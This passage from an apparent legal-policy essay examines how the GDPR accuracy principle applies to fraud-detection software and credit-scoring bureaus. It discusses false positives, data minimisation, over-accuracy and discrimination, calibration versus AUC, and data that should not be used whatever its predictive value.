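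Suppose that 50 of 10,000 benefit claims are fraudulent, and that software flags 40 of them along with 2% of the honest claims. It then flags 239 people, of whom 199, or 83%, are honest. If the authority stops payments at once, some of those honest people may be unable to pay their rent before anyone discovers the mistake. Suppose instead that a caseworker reviews each file first and clears nine in ten of the honest people, but also one in ten of the fraudsters. About 20 honest people and 36 fraudsters remain flagged, so the share who are honest falls to about 36%. That is still too high to stop payments without hearing the people concerned.

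The CJEU has taken a similar view of the software that screens air passengers for possible links to crime. As Häuselmann and Custers report, the Court noted in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) that such screening produces a "fairly substantial number of false positives". It held that authorities should prefer the result of an individual human review to the automated result. The Court limited what authorities may do with an unreviewed match, but it did not ban the software for producing false positives.

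The way developers train a fraud system can also introduce error. The AEPD points out that such systems may need deliberately biased training data. If only 50 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, the software has few frauds to learn from, so developers often train it on data with a higher share of frauds than occurs in reality. Unless they adjust the results afterwards, the software will greatly overstate the probability that a claimant is a fraudster. An authority that shows this probability to caseworkers should check it against the outcomes of past investigations.

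### The pressure to collect more data

Requiring accuracy can give organisations a reason to collect more data. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (Biega and Finck, 2021) gives the example of a profile based on product ratings or search queries, which goes out of date if the person's tastes change after the company stops collecting data. Data minimisation favours collecting less, and Article 5 does not rank its principles. The AEPD sees the same conflict and adds that excessive quality requirements make projects more expensive, which may lead organisations to abandon useful research.

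Part of the conflict disappears because the minimisation principle requires data to be "adequate" as well as limited to what is necessary. Biega and Finck accept that adequacy may require more data about a group if a model makes more mistakes about its members because too few of them were in its training data. A company can also delete old data as it collects new data. In 2019, Google introduced automatic deletion of search and location data after 3 to 18 months, and in 2020 it made this the default for new users.

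Improving a bad prediction also doesn't always require more data. Biega and Finck cite guidance from Norway's data protection authority that the quality of training data can matter more than the quantity. The bureau can reduce its deduction for young accounts from 0.9 to 0.3 using records it already holds, so it can't use data minimisation to justify leaving Anna's score at 86%.

Rent records are a harder case because the bureau would have to collect new data about everybody to improve the forecast. Biega and Finck ask whether additional data must improve results on average or for each person who supplies them. Of the 1,000 people with files like Anna's, the 600 who always paid their rent would get higher scores. The forecast would improve on average, but the other 400 would give up their privacy and get lower scores.

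Biega and Finck warn that data minimisation may give a company a reason to choose an algorithm that works badly with little data, so that it can justify collecting more. A bureau that says it needs extra data for accuracy should therefore have to show that a simpler method would do substantially worse.

### When greater accuracy does harm

According to Biasin, Chen also argues that "over-accuracy" can bring new forms of discrimination and reduce people's freedom to act. Chen gives the example of a scoring system which finds that people without a college degree who live in a certain neighbourhood and are loyal to certain brands are more likely to default. Discrimination law does not protect any of these categories, so a lender may be free to use this pattern, even though it disadvantages people for reasons largely beyond their control. People may also lose some freedom in everyday life, for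 instance if they avoid a cheap supermarket because they fear what a lender will conclude from their shopping there.

The example of the rent records shows how better information can hurt people who would have repaid. The second lender in the earlier example earns €300 on a repaid loan, loses €900 on a failed one and accepts anyone with at least a 75% chance of repaying. With the first bureau's score of 86%, it accepts all 1,000 people. With the second bureau's more informative scores, it refuses the 400 whose probability is 74%, although 296 of them would have repaid. Refusing them saves the lender an average of €12 per loan, or €4,800 in total. The same information helps 600 people get a loan from the first lender, which requires 90% and would refuse everyone if it used the first bureau's score.

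Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, found some support for Chen's concern in 20,000 applications to an online lender in southern Europe. A logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734, and the approval rate for a disadvantaged group, defined by ethnicity and social position, was 67% of the rate for other applicants. A neural network raised the AUC to 0.792, but the disadvantaged group's approval rate fell to 58% of the rate for other applicants.

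Better predictions did not require this harm. When Alcarva trained a model to ignore differences between the groups, the AUC was 0.765 and the disadvantaged group's approval rate rose to 84% of the others'. This model ranked applicants better than the logistic regression and treated the groups more equally. However, the correction reduces privacy, because the lender must know or estimate who belongs to the disadvantaged group. Biega and Finck likewise note that a controller that deletes sensitive characteristics, such as gender, may no longer be able to check whether its system is fair.

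The logistic regression also shows why a regulator should not equate a higher AUC with greater accuracy. Its Brier score was 0.162 (lower is better), but giving every applicant the default rate of 15.2% as their risk would have produced a score of about 0.129. If the model was tested on applicants with that default rate, it ranked them usefully but gave them poor probabilities. Better calibration would have made the predictions more accurate without any new data.

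Chen's argument means that a court should not require a bureau to use every piece of information that would improve its forecasts. It does not justify tolerating a faulty formula, because it concerns accuracy beyond what the purpose requires, whereas Anna is complaining about a deduction that is three times too large.

### Legal uncertainty for controllers

If the required level depends on six factors, a bureau cannot know exactly where a court will set it. This uncertainty is hardest for engineers, who need a measurable rule to build software. Biega and Finck cite a study which found that developers use different methods to minimise data. They doubt that courts' case-by-case judgements can be turned into a formula, and suggest that the EDPB issue more concrete guidance, which lawyers and engineers in each company could turn into specific rules.

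The uncertainty is greatest near the threshold, and many faults are not near it. A bureau can tell without a court ruling that an estimate of 86% is wrong for 4,000 people who repay at a rate of 92%. For less obvious cases, it can choose a level of accuracy before running its tests, then record its reasons and the results. This would not bind a court, but the bureau could use it to show that it had taken the problem seriously. Where the law was unclear, a data protection authority could order the bureau to correct its formula without fining it.

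A small user of scores has a better excuse than a bureau for not testing a score's accuracy. A landlord with four flats has too few tenants to do so, and can reasonably rely on the bureau's accuracy figures if the bureau publishes them. But the landlord still decides how to use the score, and using it to choose between two applicants with similar incomes requires less accuracy than using it to reject everyone below a certain number.

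### Accurate predictions that nobody should use

Some predictions about people may be unacceptable however accurate they are. Chen's example suggests this, as does Wachter and Mittelstadt's demand that an inference be acceptable. Even if people who visit debt advice websites default more often, and the lender's scores are perfectly calibrated, lowering these people's scores for this reason would discourage them from seeking help.

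The accuracy principle cannot solve this problem, because it gives no reason to reject a correct prediction. The cost calculation cannot solve it either, because a large enough saving would outweigh any harm. Other rules have to determine which data a bureau may use, such as discrimination law, the GDPR's principle of fairness or the list of banned data in Germany's section 37a. An authority should ask whether a bureau may use the data before it asks how accurate the result must be.

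Such bans also harm people, including borrowers who would have repaid. If the rent records came from bank accounts, section 37a would keep them out of the score. The 600 people who always paid their rent would then stay at 86%, and the lender that requires 90% would refuse all of them, although 564 would have repaid. A parliament should weigh these refusals against financial privacy, and may decide that privacy matters more.
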